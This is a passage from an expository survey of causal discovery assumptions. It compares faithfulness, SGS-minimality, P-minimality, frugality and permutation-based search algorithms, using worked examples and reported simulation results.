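A fourth variable can show which of the three is the collider. Suppose a power switch determines whether the coins affect the bell, and the bell rings only by occasional error when the switch is off. The switch is then associated with the bell but not with either coin. Given the bell and the second coin, however, the switch and the first coin are dependent. If the first coin were the collider, the bell and the second coin would be its parents, and they would separate it from the switch. The same reasoning rules out the second coin, so the bell must be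 the collider. If the switch were an effect of the bell, the bell would separate it from the coins, so the switch must be another cause of the bell.

Marx and colleagues cite foreign-exchange data as an example of strong three-way interactions. They also give a provably correct algorithm for finding each variable's parents, children and children's other parents, but leave a full search for causal graphs to later work.

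Hourican and Quax (2026), in *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness*, tried to build one. In their main example, X and Y are fair binary variables, Z records whether they differ (their "exclusive or", or XOR) with a 5% error rate, and W copies Z with a 10% error rate. An ordinary search can lose the link between X and Z at two stages. It may first drop X from the candidates for Z because the two are independent given W. If it keeps X, it later tests X and Z for independence without conditioning and removes their link.

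Hourican and Quax changed both stages. "Reactivation" keeps X if conditioning on another variable, such as Y, makes X dependent on Z again. "Protection" keeps the links from two variables to Z if together they carry over 0.3 bits more information about Z than the sum of what each carries alone. They tried every combination of the two changes on the same 20 samples of 10,000 cases. The search found both of Z's causes in all 20 samples when it used both changes, and in none when it used only one. Adding protection also produced about one extra false link per sample.

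Finding these links doesn't identify the graph, since each of the three possible colliders has a different pair of links. Hourican and Quax therefore also wrote a search that returns every graph satisfying the Markov condition, SGS-minimality and a version of 2-adjacency faithfulness. They tested it on 50 samples of 10,000 cases with a much weaker XOR relation, in which Z differed from the XOR value 45% of the time. The search kept all the correct alternatives in 48 samples. A method that started by fixing one set of links never did, because no single set fits all three colliders. When the error rate was 49%, their search succeeded in only 12 samples.

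The results also depend on how one interprets the assumption. Marx and colleagues do not make clear whether X must be pairwise independent of both other variables or only one of them. When one of the two causes in the XOR example is biased, Hourican and Quax find that no graph qualifies if X must be independent of both, and four qualify if one is enough.

For an ordinary faithful chain of four variables, PC recovered the whole equivalence class in 49 of 50 samples, compared with 42 for the broader search. In recordings of 18 neural units, the protection rule was never triggered, so there was no sign of the strong XOR relations it was meant to preserve.

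The broader search also returned graphs much less often as the number of variables grew. It returned at least one graph for 188 of 200 datasets with four variables, 108 of 200 with six, and 51 of 200 with eight. Hourican and Quax stopped all 400 searches with twelve or twenty variables before they finished, and only one of those had found any acceptable graph.

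## Minimality conditions, stated as rules and as claims

Faithfulness and some of its weaker forms can rule out every graph, but SGS-minimality and P-minimality always leave at least one. These two conditions exclude graphs more complicated than the distribution requires. SGS-minimality compares graphs by their arrows, and P-minimality compares them by the independences they entail.

A Markovian graph is SGS-minimal if deleting arrows from it never leaves another Markovian graph. SGS stands for Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, although Verma and Pearl had used the same idea in 1988. A Markovian graph is P-minimal if no other Markovian graph entails all its independences and more. The P stands for Pearl. Forster and colleagues note that he defended the condition on the grounds that simpler theories constrain the data more and are easier to falsify. The names come from Zhang, whose paper compares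 the two conditions with faithfulness as three versions of Ockham's razor.

The conditions differ in the coin example, where X2 is the number of heads from coins X1 and X3. The Markovian graphs are the collider X1 → X2 ← X3, which entails the only independence (between the two coins), and the six complete graphs. Two of the complete graphs have arrows from both coins into X2. These two are not SGS-minimal, because deleting the arrow between the coins leaves the collider.

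The other four are SGS-minimal. One of them is the graph of the coin machine, with the arrows X1 → X2, X1 → X3 and X2 → X3. Deleting any one arrow makes the graph entail something false:

- without X1 → X3, the coins are independent given X2;
- without X1 → X2, the first coin is independent of the number of heads;
- without X2 → X3, the second coin is independent of the number of heads given the first.

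But the machine's graph is not P-minimal. It entails no independences, whereas the collider correctly entails that the coins are independent. Deleting arrows isn't enough to turn the machine's graph into the collider, because the arrow between X2 and X3 would also have to be reversed. SGS-minimality therefore leaves five candidates here, and P-minimality leaves one.

SGS-minimality also treats equivalent graphs differently. All six complete graphs entail the same independences, yet two fail the condition and four pass. Lam finds that only one other razor in a comparison of eleven, triangle faithfulness, distinguishes between equivalent graphs.

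### The order of strength

Faithfulness is the strongest of Zhang's three razors, followed by P-minimality and then SGS-minimality. A faithful graph entails every independence in the distribution, and no Markovian graph can entail more, so every faithful graph is P-minimal. Deleting an arrow from a graph keeps all the independences the graph entails and adds at least one. If the smaller graph is still Markovian, the original was not P-minimal, so every P-minimal graph is SGS-minimal.

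P-minimality is closer to faithfulness than this ordering makes it seem. Whenever a faithful graph exists, P-minimality selects exactly the faithful graphs, because every other Markovian graph entails only some of the independences that a faithful graph entails.

As a result, P-minimality doesn't help with Hesslow's example, where only the false collider is P-minimal. Someone who gave up faithfulness because of this example and adopted P-minimality as a safer assumption would still infer the false collider.

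### When no graph is faithful

Zhang states all three razors both ontologically, as claims about the true graph, and methodologically, as rules for rejecting candidate graphs. In *SAT-Based Causal Discovery under Weaker Assumptions* (2017), Zhalama, Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers usually treat the causal Markov condition as a principle about the nature of causation, but often treat faithfulness as a rule in the spirit of Ockham's razor.

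If a faithful graph exists, P-minimality and faithfulness reject the same graphs when used as rules, and are either both true or both false when read as claims. They differ only when no graph is faithful, as in the bell example. The claim that the true graph is faithful is then detectably false, and the faithfulness rule rejects every candidate.

In this case, P-minimality rejects only the six complete graphs and leaves the three colliders. The true graph is one of these three, so the claim is true and the rule is useful, although the investigator still has to find out which variable is the effect.

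The disadvantage is that no distribution can refute the claim that the true graph is P-minimal, because every distribution has at least one P-minimal graph. An investigator who follows the rule will get an answer even when the claim is false, whereas one who relies on faithfulness will sometimes discover the problem. The better choice depends on whether accepting a wrong graph is worse than rejecting the right one.

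In practice, a rule can reject every graph even when the true graph is faithful, because with limited data some tests give wrong results, and the results together may fit no graph. Zhalama and colleagues studied this problem with a general-purpose program that searches for graphs satisfying a list of logical constraints. Each independence the tests find rules out every open path between the two variables under faithfulness, but rules out less under weaker assumptions. In their simulations, weakening faithfulness greatly reduced the conflicts between constraints and made the searches substantially faster. They tested SGS-minimality together with triangle faithfulness, but left out P-minimality because they had not found a concise way to encode it.

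### Cancellation without triangles

As a claim about the true graph, P-minimality is false in Hesslow's example because two routes cancel. But two routes can also cancel without making it false. Suppose exercise increases appetite, which increases weight, and also increases energy use, which reduces weight. With invented numbers, the equations might be:

- Appetite = 0.5 × Exercise + U
- Energy use = 0.5 × Exercise + V
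- Weight = 0.4 × Appetite − 0.4 × Energy use + W

The noise terms are independent of each other and of exercise. The total effect of exercise on weight is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0, so the two are independent. The true graph doesn't entail this independence, so it is not faithful, but it is P-minimal.

The difference is that this graph contains no triangle. Lam credits Zhang with the general result that if the true graph satisfies SGS-minimality and triangle faithfulness, it is also P-minimal. The proof follows the earlier one about undetectable failures of faithfulness, but compares the true graph with any Markovian graph that entails all of its independences and more, rather than with a faithful graph. Given SGS-minimality, the two graphs must differ on whether some variable is a collider. They can differ in this way only at a triangle in the true graph, and the other graph then entails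 an independence that violates triangle faithfulness.

A graph with no triangles satisfies triangle faithfulness automatically, so for such graphs P-minimality is as safe an assumption as SGS-minimality, even if the routes cancel exactly. A graph with only a few triangles has few places where P-minimality can fail. This is some reassurance for sparse graphs, but triangles are common in studies of mediation, because a cause that works both directly and through one measured variable always forms a triangle. Measuring another variable on one of the routes can remove the triangle, as measuring blood flow did in Hesslow's example.

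Even where P-minimality is safe, it may not narrow the candidates much. In the exercise example, the true graph entails two independences: exercise and weight are independent given appetite and energy use, and appetite and energy use are independent given exercise. A rival graph has arrows from exercise and weight to both appetite and energy use, and a fifth arrow from appetite to energy use. It entails only that exercise and weight are independent. No Markovian graph entails both this independence and another, so the rival is also P-minimal.

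Forster and colleagues object to P-minimality because of cases like this. They ask why, if it is good to entail more of the independences in the data, it should matter whether one graph's list contains all of the other's. Zhalama and colleagues consider a rule that counts independences instead and keeps only the graphs that entail the most, which would reject the rival here. In support of P-minimality, Lam cites a 2020 result by Lin and Zhang that violating it means losing certain important convergence properties, which concern how a method approaches the truth as data accumulate. This supports P-minimality as a rule for learning, but doesn't show that every true graph is P-minimal.

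### When researchers know the causal order

Researchers sometimes know which variables come first, for instance because they know when each took its value. Zhang finds that this knowledge has a large effect on the rules.

Giving each variable arrows from the smallest set of variables earlier in the causal order that makes it independent of all the other earlier ones produces an SGS-minimal graph. If every combination of values has positive probability, that smallest set is unique, so each order has exactly one SGS-minimal graph. Every other Markovian graph with that order contains all the same arrows and some extra ones.

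In Hesslow's example, suppose researchers know the order is pills, pregnancy, thrombosis. Pregnancy depends on pills, so it gets an arrow from pills. Thrombosis depends on pills given pregnancy and on pregnancy given pills, so it gets arrows from both. The result is the true graph, even though the two routes cancel. The order rules out the false collider, which makes thrombosis a cause of pregnancy.

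Researchers get the same answer if they apply P-minimality as a rule to the remaining candidates. The SGS-minimal graph has the fewest arrows of any Markovian graph with this order, and it entails every independence that the others entail. As a claim about all possible graphs, however, P-minimality is still false here, because the collider entails more independences. No remaining candidate satisfies faithfulness, so the researchers would at least learn that faithfulness had failed, which they could not tell from the distribution alone.

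Without the order, SGS-minimality is a much weaker rule, because it leaves up to one graph for each ordering of the variables. In the coin example, the three variables have six orderings but give only five graphs, because two of the orderings lead to the collider.

### SGS-minimality and the meaning of "direct cause"

SGS-minimality can be defended without appealing to simplicity. The philosopher James Woodward proposed in 2003 that X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probabilities while all the other variables stay fixed. Zhang and Spirtes (2011), in *Intervention, determinism, and the causal minimality condition*, argue that anyone who accepts this kind of account and the causal Markov condition must also accept SGS-minimality, provided that every combination of the variables' values has positive probability.

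The rough argument starts by supposing that the true graph is not SGS-minimal. Then one can delete some arrow X → Y and still have a Markovian graph, so X and Y are independent given Y's other parents. Since every combination of values occurs, Y has the same probabilities whatever the value of X, for any fixed values of the other parents. On the interventionist account, the same would hold if someone set X and the other parents to those values. No intervention on X could then change Y while the other variables stayed fixed, so X would not be a direct cause of Y, and the arrow should not have been in the true graph.

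On this view, SGS-minimality follows from what the arrows mean, and is not an extra assumption that nature is simple. The argument doesn't extend to P-minimality. In Hesslow's example, an intervention on the pill that held pregnancy fixed would change the risk of thrombosis, so the pill is a direct cause by Woodward's definition, even though the true graph is not P-minimal.

### How determinism breaks the argument

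If some combinations of values never occur, the argument fails. Suppose a hospital gives drug A to half its patients and, by a strict rule, gives drug B to exactly the same patients. The chance of recovery is 30% with neither drug, 50% with either one alone and 70% with both. The true graph has the arrows A → B, A → Recovery and B → Recovery.

In the hospital's records, every patient had both drugs or neither. Once we know whether a patient had B, we also know whether they had A, so recovery is independent of A given B. We can therefore delete A → Recovery and still have a Markovian graph. By the same reasoning, we could delete B → Recovery instead. The true graph is therefore not SGS-minimal, even though giving A without B would raise the chance of recovery from 30% to 50%.

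The two smaller graphs also imply different chances of recovery if a doctor gave B alone. The chance is 70% in the graph without A → Recovery and 30% in the graph without B → Recovery, while the true chance is 50%. Knowing the causal order wouldn't help, since both smaller graphs have the same order as the true one.

Determinism doesn't always cause this problem. The wristband in the earlier hospital example violated faithfulness, but it affected nothing else, so every arrow in the true graph was necessary and the graph was SGS-minimal. The problem arises here because a variable and its exact copy both affect the same outcome.

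Zhang and Spirtes accept that SGS-minimality can be false in such cases, but argue that the interventionist account still gives a pragmatic reason to use it. They think we should judge an assumption partly by how people will use the inferred graph to reason about what would happen in other circumstances. In the drug example, even someone with the true graph could not use the records to predict the effect of B alone, because no patient has had B alone. Where the records do allow a prediction from the true graph, such as the effect of giving A and letting the rule add B, the smaller graphs give the same prediction.

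This is a limited reason to follow SGS-minimality as a rule, and not a reason to believe it as a claim. The true graph would leave open what B does on its own, whereas each smaller graph gives a definite but wrong answer. A researcher who noticed that the two drugs always went together would do better to report that the data can't separate their effects.

### From minimality back to direct causes

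Gebharter and Schurz (2014), in *How Occam's Razor Provides a Neat Definition of Direct Causation*, reverse the argument from Woodward's definition to SGS-minimality. They assume SGS-minimality and the Markov condition and derive the definition.

They first prove that a Markovian graph is SGS-minimal if and only if every arrow is "productive". An arrow X → Y is productive if X and Y are dependent given Y's other parents. If they were independent, Y's probabilities given all its parents would equal its probabilities given the other parents alone. The factorisation would then still hold without the arrow, so one could delete it.

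They then add a switch for every variable except Y. Each switch forces its variable to a particular value when on and has no effect when off. The switch for X can affect Y only through X, and must be independent of anything that affects Y by another route. They prove that the graph contains X → Y exactly when Y's probabilities can depend on the switch for X while the other switches hold everything else fixed. The theorem assumes that suitable switches exist and that the enlarged graph satisfies both the Markov condition and SGS-minimality.

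Each assumption supports one half of the proof. If there is an arrow from X to Y, productivity guarantees that Y depends on X for some values of Y's other parents. The switches can set the other parents to those values, and then changing X changes Y. Conversely, if Y depends on the switch for X, the Markov condition requires an open path between them. The switches hold Y's other parents fixed, which blocks any path that reaches Y through them, so there must be an arrow from X to Y.

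Some variables have no such switches. Nobody can force a uranium atom to decay at a chosen moment, and trying to control one of two entangled photons would destroy the entanglement. Gebharter and Schurz therefore prove a second theorem for interventions that only change the probabilities of X's values. With these interventions, cancellation is possible again. Suppose a low, medium or high dose gives a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of recovery, and an intervention moves patients from the medium dose to the low and high doses in equal numbers. The overall chance of recovery stays at 50%, even though recovery depends strongly on the dose.

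To deal with this, they add a second intervention that acts on Y itself and can change how Y responds to one value of its parents at a time. If this intervention raised recovery at the high dose to 90%, moving the patients would raise the overall chance of recovery from 50% to 55%, making the effect of the dose visible.

Gebharter and Schurz argue that their results give a reason to accept Ockham's razor beyond its use as a rule of method, because anyone who wants a neat interventionist definition of direct causation should assume SGS-minimality. But wanting a neat definition isn't evidence that true graphs are minimal, and the theorems already assume minimality. The drug example still holds, because the hospital's rule makes both drugs' arrows unproductive while each drug remains a direct cause by Woodward's definition. If the hospital added switches that sometimes gave one drug without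 the other, every combination would occur, and both arrows would be productive in the enlarged model.

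## Frugality, or choosing the fewest arrows

Frugality compares any two Markovian graphs by counting their arrows, whereas P-minimality can compare two graphs only if one entails every independence that the other entails. A Markovian graph is frugal if no other Markovian graph has fewer arrows. The rule of method is to reject every graph that is not frugal, and the claim about the world is that the true graph is frugal.

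A stronger version of the claim came first, in Raskutti and Uhler's *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations* (2013). Their sparsest Markov representation assumption, also known as unique frugality, states that the true graph is frugal and that every other frugal graph is Markov equivalent to it. Forster and colleagues (2018) named the weaker version and gave it a philosophical defence.

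The two versions differ when graphs from different equivalence classes tie for the fewest arrows. In the example of the bell and the two coins, three colliders tie, so the true graph is frugal but not uniquely frugal.

### The sparsest permutation algorithm

Raskutti and Uhler's algorithm finds the frugal graphs by trying every ordering, or permutation, of the variables:

1. Take one ordering. For each pair of variables, draw an arrow from the earlier to the later if they are dependent given all the other variables that precede the later one.
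2. Count the arrows.
3. Repeat for every other ordering, and keep the graphs with the fewest arrows.

Suppose both connections in the gas grill's chain, Knob → Gas → Flame, are imperfect, so that every combination of values sometimes occurs. The only independence is then between knob and flame given gas.

| Ordering | Resulting graph | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Knob, gas, flame | Knob → Gas → Flame | 2 |
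| Gas, knob, flame | Knob ← Gas → Flame | 2 |
| Gas, flame, knob | Knob ← Gas → Flame | 2 |
| Flame, gas, knob | Knob ← Gas ← Flame | 2 |
| Knob, flame, gas | Complete | 3 |
| Flame, knob, gas | Complete | 3 |

When gas comes last, the algorithm compares knob and flame without conditioning on gas, finds them dependent, and draws an unnecessary arrow. The other four orderings give three different graphs, which make up the true graph's equivalence class.

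If every combination of values has positive probability, step 1 produces the only SGS-minimal graph for each ordering. Every frugal graph is SGS-minimal, so the search finds them all. But it is slow, since even ten variables have 3,628,800 orderings, and each ordering requires the results of 45 tests, one for each pair of variables. Later greedy versions examine only some of the orderings.

A matrix calculation can replace the tests for linear models with normal noise. For each ordering, the inverse of the covariance matrix factorises into triangular matrices whose nonzero off-diagonal entries correspond to the arrows. The task is to find the ordering that gives the most zeros. Engineers have good shortcuts for this problem, but no known method solves it exactly and quickly in every case.

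### Performance on finite samples

Raskutti and Uhler tested the sparsest permutation algorithm on random linear models with three to eight variables and normal noise. They generated 100 models for each setting, with arrow strengths between 0.25 and 1 in absolute value, and drew samples of 1,000 and 10,000 cases. The algorithm found exactly the right adjacencies more often than PC or SGS, mainly because those two missed true adjacencies. Its advantage grew with the number of variables.

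The new algorithm also did better than two popular methods that score graphs, except when the true graph was complete. One of these, greedy equivalence search, did well on complete graphs because it tended to add too many arrows everywhere. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the new algorithm, because the researchers counted it as a failure whenever the sparsest graphs had different adjacencies. But eight variables is a very small problem, and these results concern adjacencies, not the direction of the arrows.

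The sparsest permutation algorithm tolerates false independences better than false dependences. Suppose the true graph is the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → X4, and every test is right except one, which wrongly finds X1 and X4 dependent given X2 and X3. SGS still removes the link between X1 and X4, because it also finds them independent given X3 alone. The sparsest permutation algorithm uses only one test per pair in each ordering, so every ordering gives at least four arrows, and the algorithm can't return the three-arrow chain.

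Near-cancellation is also still a problem. If the pill and thrombosis have a correlation of 0.01 that the tests miss, the algorithm will return the false collider, just as PC does. Raskutti and Uhler proved that their method is uniformly consistent under a "strong" form of unique frugality, which treats all partial correlations up to some λ as zero. This assumption is weaker than strong faithfulness with the same λ. They did not calculate how often it fails, which they expected to be harder than calculating how often strong faithfulness fails.

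### Why adjacency faithfulness implies frugality

Suppose the true graph G satisfies adjacency faithfulness, and let H be any other Markovian graph. If two variables are not adjacent in H, some set d-separates them there, and they are independent given that set because H is Markovian. Adjacency faithfulness then implies that they are not adjacent in G. Every adjacency in G is therefore also in H, so H has at least as many arrows as G, and G is frugal.

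If H has the same number of arrows as G, it must have the same adjacencies. Under orientation faithfulness, it also has the same unshielded colliders, which makes it equivalent to G. Adjacency and orientation faithfulness together therefore imply unique frugality.

Adjacency faithfulness does not guarantee uniqueness. In the detonator example, a collider and the true chain are both Markovian and have the same number of arrows.

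So whenever a faithful graph exists, the frugal graphs are exactly the faithful ones. Frugality also implies P-minimality. If G is not P-minimal, some graph H satisfies the Markov condition and entails all of G's independences and more. Every adjacency in H is then also in G, but G must have at least one more, because two graphs with the same adjacencies are either equivalent or each entail an independence that the other lacks. H therefore has fewer arrows, so G is not frugal.

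### Recovering the true graph when none is faithful

Forster and colleagues give an example where frugality succeeds but faithfulness fails. Intelligence and networking skills both help a scientist win a Nobel Prize, and intelligent people are more likely to attend schools that teach networking. The arrows are IQ → School, School → Networking, IQ → Prize and Networking → Prize.

The prize is a common effect of IQ and networking skills. A laureate with poor networking skills is probably very intelligent, so if IQ had no effect on school, IQ and school would be negatively associated among laureates. But IQ has a positive effect on school. If this effect exactly cancels the negative association, IQ and school are independent given the prize.

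To see this in numbers, replace the prize with a continuous score for scientific recognition. Let IQ and the noise terms U, V and W be independent and normal, each with a variance of 1:

- School = 0.5 × IQ + U
- Networking = School + V
- Recognition = IQ + Networking + W

The covariance of IQ and school is 0.5. Recognition has a variance of 5.25, and its covariances with IQ and school are 1.5 and 1.75. The covariance of IQ and school given recognition is therefore

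0.5 − (1.5 × 1.75) / 5.25 = 0.

The distribution contains three independences:

- IQ and networking are independent given school;
- school and recognition are independent given IQ and networking;
- IQ and school are independent given recognition.

The true graph entails only the first two. A faithful graph would have no arrow joining any of these three pairs, which would leave the line School – Networking – Recognition – IQ. Whichever way its arrows pointed, this graph would entail that school and recognition are independent, either unconditionally or given networking alone. Neither independence holds, so no graph is faithful.

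Every Markovian graph must contain the three links in that line, because those pairs are dependent whatever one conditions on. Three arrows are not enough, so a fourth is needed. The fourth must join IQ and school, because a graph with the fourth arrow anywhere else still entails a false independence. Of the graphs with these four links, only the true graph and its equivalents are Markovian, so the true graph is uniquely frugal.

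The true graph's equivalence class has three members, although Forster and colleagues describe the graph as the only one. Reversing the arrow between IQ and school, either alone or together with the one between school and networking, leaves the independences unchanged.

PC would fail here because it would delete the link between IQ and school as soon as it found them independent given recognition. The sparsest permutation algorithm uses that independence only in some orderings. For example, with the ordering IQ, recognition, school, networking, it omits the arrow between IQ and school but has to add arrows between IQ and networking and between school and recognition. The result has five arrows, one more than the true graph.

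### Ties between equivalence classes

Their four-variable thrombosis example is like the earlier one with blood flow, except that the fourth variable is the level of a chemical that pregnancy raises and that causes thrombosis. The pill's two effects on thrombosis again cancel, and no graph is faithful.

The true graph has four arrows and entails two of the three independences in the distribution, but not the one between the pill and thrombosis. A rival graph also has four arrows: Pill → Pregnancy, Pill → Chemical, Chemical → Pregnancy and Thrombosis → Chemical. It entails that independence but misses another of the three, between the pill and the chemical given pregnancy. No Markovian graph has fewer arrows, so frugality leaves both graphs, along with two others equivalent to the true one.

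A little medical knowledge can break this tie, which the distribution alone can't do. In the rival graph, thrombosis changes the level of the chemical, which in turn causes pregnancy. A doctor would reject this immediately. Conservative PC is less helpful because it removes the link between the pill and thrombosis and returns a structure that is not Markovian.

In both of these examples and the bell example, the true graph violates adjacency faithfulness but is still frugal, so frugality is a strictly weaker assumption than adjacency faithfulness.

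### When the true graph is not frugal

Frugality doesn't help with Hesslow's original example. The true graph has three arrows and the false collider has two, so frugality selects the collider. The same happens in every undetectable failure of faithfulness, because the graphs with the fewest arrows are then the false but faithful ones.

Frugality can also be false when the failure of faithfulness is detectable. In the Nobel example, a system with the five-arrow graph could generate exactly the same distribution, and frugality would then wrongly select the four-arrow graph. P-minimality would allow both graphs, and faithfulness would rule out both. Forster and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though frugality also recovers the true graph in more cases than faithfulness does.

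The five-arrow graph contains triangles. Raskutti and Uhler state a theorem which implies that, in linear models with normal noise, a true graph without triangles is always among the sparsest. If so, researchers who knew there were no triangles could trust the algorithm's output to include the true graph. But the theorem does not hold when enough cancellations occur together. Suppose A and B are independent causes, and each of the other variables has its own independent noise term:

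- M = A + B + noise
- K = M + noise
- Y1 = K − A − B + noise
- Y2 = K − A − B + noise

This graph has nine arrows and no triangles. The effects of A and B on Y1 and Y2 cancel, so both outcomes are independent of A and B. With the ordering A, B, Y1, Y2, K, M, the algorithm draws one arrow from Y1 to Y2, four arrows into K, and three into M. That makes eight arrows, one fewer than in the true graph, so the true graph is not frugal. It is still P-minimal, because every SGS-minimal true graph without triangles is P-minimal.

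This example requires four exact cancellations, which would be a remarkable coincidence in an unregulated system but less surprising in a machine designed to remove the influence of A and B from its outputs.

### Basic independences and testability

Forster and colleagues argue that frugality has a better claim than its rivals to be a principle of simplicity, because it ranks all Markovian graphs. The two minimality conditions don't do this. Neither does faithfulness, since a graph is either faithful or not, and sometimes no graph is. Forster and colleagues call faithfulness "a simplifying assumption, rather than an assumption about simplicity". Faithful graphs do tend to be simple, but on this view that is because they have few arrows.

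Counting causes also seems to match ordinary judgement. Lam cites psychological experiments in which people judged an explanation's simplicity by how many causes it invoked. These results make frugality a natural reading of Ockham's maxim, but they are not evidence that the true graph has few arrows.

The main argument of Forster and colleagues connects missing arrows to testable predictions. Start with a complete graph, which entails no independences, and delete one arrow at a time. Each deletion of an arrow X → Y adds a "basic independence": Y is independent of X given Y's remaining parents. For example, one can reach the chain W → X → Y → Z from a complete graph with the same ordering in three steps:

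- delete W → Z, so that Z is independent of W given X and Y;
- delete X → Z, so that Z is independent of X given Y;
- delete W → Y, so that Y is independent of W given X.

These three basic independences imply all seven independences between pairs of variables that the chain entails, such as that of W and Z given X. Deleting the arrows in another order gives a different list, but every such list has three items and the same implications. The number of basic independences therefore equals the number of missing arrows, and a graph with fewer arrows always entails more basic independences.

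Forster and colleagues conclude that the most frugal graphs are the most informative, because they place the most constraints on the distribution. They appeal to the common view, which Karl Popper defended, that scientists should prefer theories with more testable consequences. The argument depends on counting every basic independence equally, which one could dispute. Also, a graph that places more constraints might not rule out everything that a denser graph rules out, since the two may constrain different variables.

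The result also depends on counting only basic independences. Forster and colleagues suspected, but did not know, that frugal graphs don't always entail the most independences overall. Park and Raskutti confirmed this in *Identifiability assumptions for directed graphical models with feedback*, using two five-variable graphs that are Markovian for the same distribution. One has six arrows and entails six independences between pairs, while the other has seven arrows and entails seven. The six-arrow graph is uniquely frugal, but the seven-arrow graph entails more independences than any other Markovian graph outside its equivalence class.

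This example weakens Raskutti and Uhler's earlier claim that any method relying only on independences needs unique frugality to be true. If the seven-arrow graph were the true one, unique frugality would be false, but a method that counted all independences would still find the right class.

### What the argument implies about truth

Forster and colleagues state frugality both as a condition on the true graph and as a rule, but they defend it mainly as a rule. They find it puzzling that philosophers have concentrated on whether true graphs are always faithful. Investigators don't know in advance which graph is true, so they need some other basis for choosing between graphs, and Forster and colleagues propose informativeness. They do not argue that true graphs are usually frugal. They also decline to say whether Popper was right, and allow that faithfulness may still be useful because it makes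 searches much faster.

Their argument gives a researcher a reason to propose and test the sparser graph first. Once the distribution is known, however, every Markovian graph is consistent with all the observational evidence, so it is less clear why the researcher should still prefer the sparser one. One possible answer is that the sparser graph predicted an independence that would otherwise have been a coincidence. But this answer assumes that such coincidences are improbable, as defenders of faithfulness must also assume. It therefore gives little support to the false collider in Hesslow's example if something has balanced the pill's effects.

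### Feedback and unmeasured causes

These results assume that causes never form a loop and that researchers have measured every common cause. Park and Raskutti studied graphs that allow loops. In these graphs, two variables with no arrow between them remain dependent whatever one conditions on if they share an effect that is also a cause of one of them. Park and Raskutti counted these "virtual" adjacencies along with the real ones, because equivalent graphs can have different numbers of arrows but always have the same total number of real and virtual adjacencies.

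On this count, faithfulness still implies frugality but no longer implies unique frugality. Park and Raskutti give two graphs with the same adjacencies that differ in the direction of one arrow. The first entails every independence that the second does, and also that X1 and X4 are unconditionally independent. Graphs without loops can't differ in this way. If the first graph is true and faithful, the second is also Markovian and ties with it, so frugality can't identify the right class, even though faithfulness would.

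Another proposed rule is to choose the graph that entails the most independences of all kinds. It has been proved to work whenever faithfulness holds, with or without loops. In simulations with five variables and samples of 100 to 1,000, both this rule and unique frugality recovered the adjacencies more often than PC did, and the new rule did best on average. Like the sparsest permutation algorithm, it required an exhaustive search.

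Unmeasured causes raise a similar doubt, which nobody seems to have settled. In *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models*, Ng, Dong and colleagues (2024) study linear models in which unmeasured variables cause all the measured ones. They remark that unique frugality may not be weaker than faithfulness in this setting, but do not prove it either way. Counting arrows is also less informative here. For instance, if two unmeasured variables have the same parents and the same children, deleting an arrow often doesn't change which distributions the graph can generate. Ng and colleagues therefore assume a generalised form of faithfulness and look for the graph with the fewest free parameters.

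## Razors defined by a search algorithm

The sparsest permutation algorithm has to try every ordering of the variables, which in practice limits it to about nine variables. There are still far fewer orderings than causal graphs, which number about 4 × 10^18 for ten variables. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to search the orderings without trying them all. In 2005, Marc Teyssier and Daphne Koller started from one ordering and repeatedly swapped neighbouring variables in it when this improved the graph's score. Evaluating a swap takes little computation, because it changes the possible parents of only two variables. But Teyssier and Koller gave no guarantee that the search would find the right graph, even with unlimited data.

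*Consistency Guarantees for Permutation-Based Causal Inference Algorithms* (Solus, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gave the first such guarantees and also used each search to define an assumption. The assumption is that the search, run on the exact distribution from every possible starting ordering, always returns a graph equivalent to the true one. Lam calls this an algorithmic razor. It fails detectably if runs from different orderings return graphs that are not equivalent, and undetectably if they all return graphs in the same wrong equivalence class. The razor is clear enough as a rule of method, but it is harder to see what it would mean as a claim about nature.

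### Reversing covered arrows

Solus and colleagues proposed two searches that build a graph from each ordering in the same way as the sparsest permutation algorithm and look for graphs with fewer arrows.

The triangle sparsest permutation search, or TSP, searches by reversing "covered" arrows. The two ends of a covered arrow otherwise have the same parents, so reversing it keeps the graph in the same equivalence class. But the reversal also changes the ordering, and some other arrows may be unnecessary under the new ordering. TSP drops them, so the number of arrows never rises. Whenever a series of reversals leads to a graph with fewer arrows, TSP continues from that graph, and it stops when no series does.

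In the coin machine example, X1 and X3 are the coins, X2 is the number of heads, and the graph has the arrows X1 → X2, X1 → X3 and X2 → X3. The arrow X2 → X3 is covered because X1 is the only parent of X2 and the only other parent of X3. Reversing this arrow gives the ordering X1, X3, X2. The coins are independent, so the arrow between them disappears, leaving the collider X1 → X2 ← X3.

This works in general because of a theorem David Chickering proved in 2002. If a graph H entails every independence that G entails, and more, then one can turn G into H by reversing covered arrows and deleting arrows, without losing an independence at any step. TSP can therefore always improve a graph that is not P-minimal, so it stops only at P-minimal graphs. When the true graph is faithful, the only P-minimal graphs are the true graph and its equivalents, so TSP returns one of them.

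### Faithfulness and unique P-minimality

Lam, Andrews and Ramsey (2022) proved in *Greedy Relaxations of the Sparsest Permutation Algorithm* that TSP cannot succeed when faithfulness fails, contrary to another claim by Solus and colleagues. Their proof uses unique P-minimality, the assumption that the true graph is P-minimal and that all P-minimal graphs are equivalent. This assumption is the same as faithfulness, although it looks weaker because it does not explicitly require the graph to entail every independence.

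Faithfulness implies unique P-minimality, because if any graph is faithful, the P-minimal graphs are exactly the faithful ones. For the converse, suppose that all P-minimal graphs are equivalent:

1. Take any independence in the distribution, say of X and Y given a set Z. List the variables in the order X, the members of Z, Y, and then all the others. Draw an arrow from each variable to every later one, except from X to Y.
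2. A set that d-separates X from Y must contain every member of Z, since each is the middle of a chain from X to Y. It must exclude every variable after Y, since each is a collider between X and Y. Only Z itself meets both requirements, and all other pairs are adjacent. The graph therefore entails this one independence and no other, so it is Markovian.
3. If the graph is not P-minimal, some Markovian graph entails this independence and more. Switch to that graph, and repeat until no such graph remains. The result is a P-minimal graph that entails the independence of X and Y given Z.
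4. All P-minimal graphs are equivalent, so they all entail this independence. The same argument applies to every other independence in the distribution. The P-minimal graphs therefore entail all of them, which makes them faithful.

In the bell example, the distribution has three independences, one for each pair of variables. Each leads to a different collider, and no two of the colliders are equivalent.

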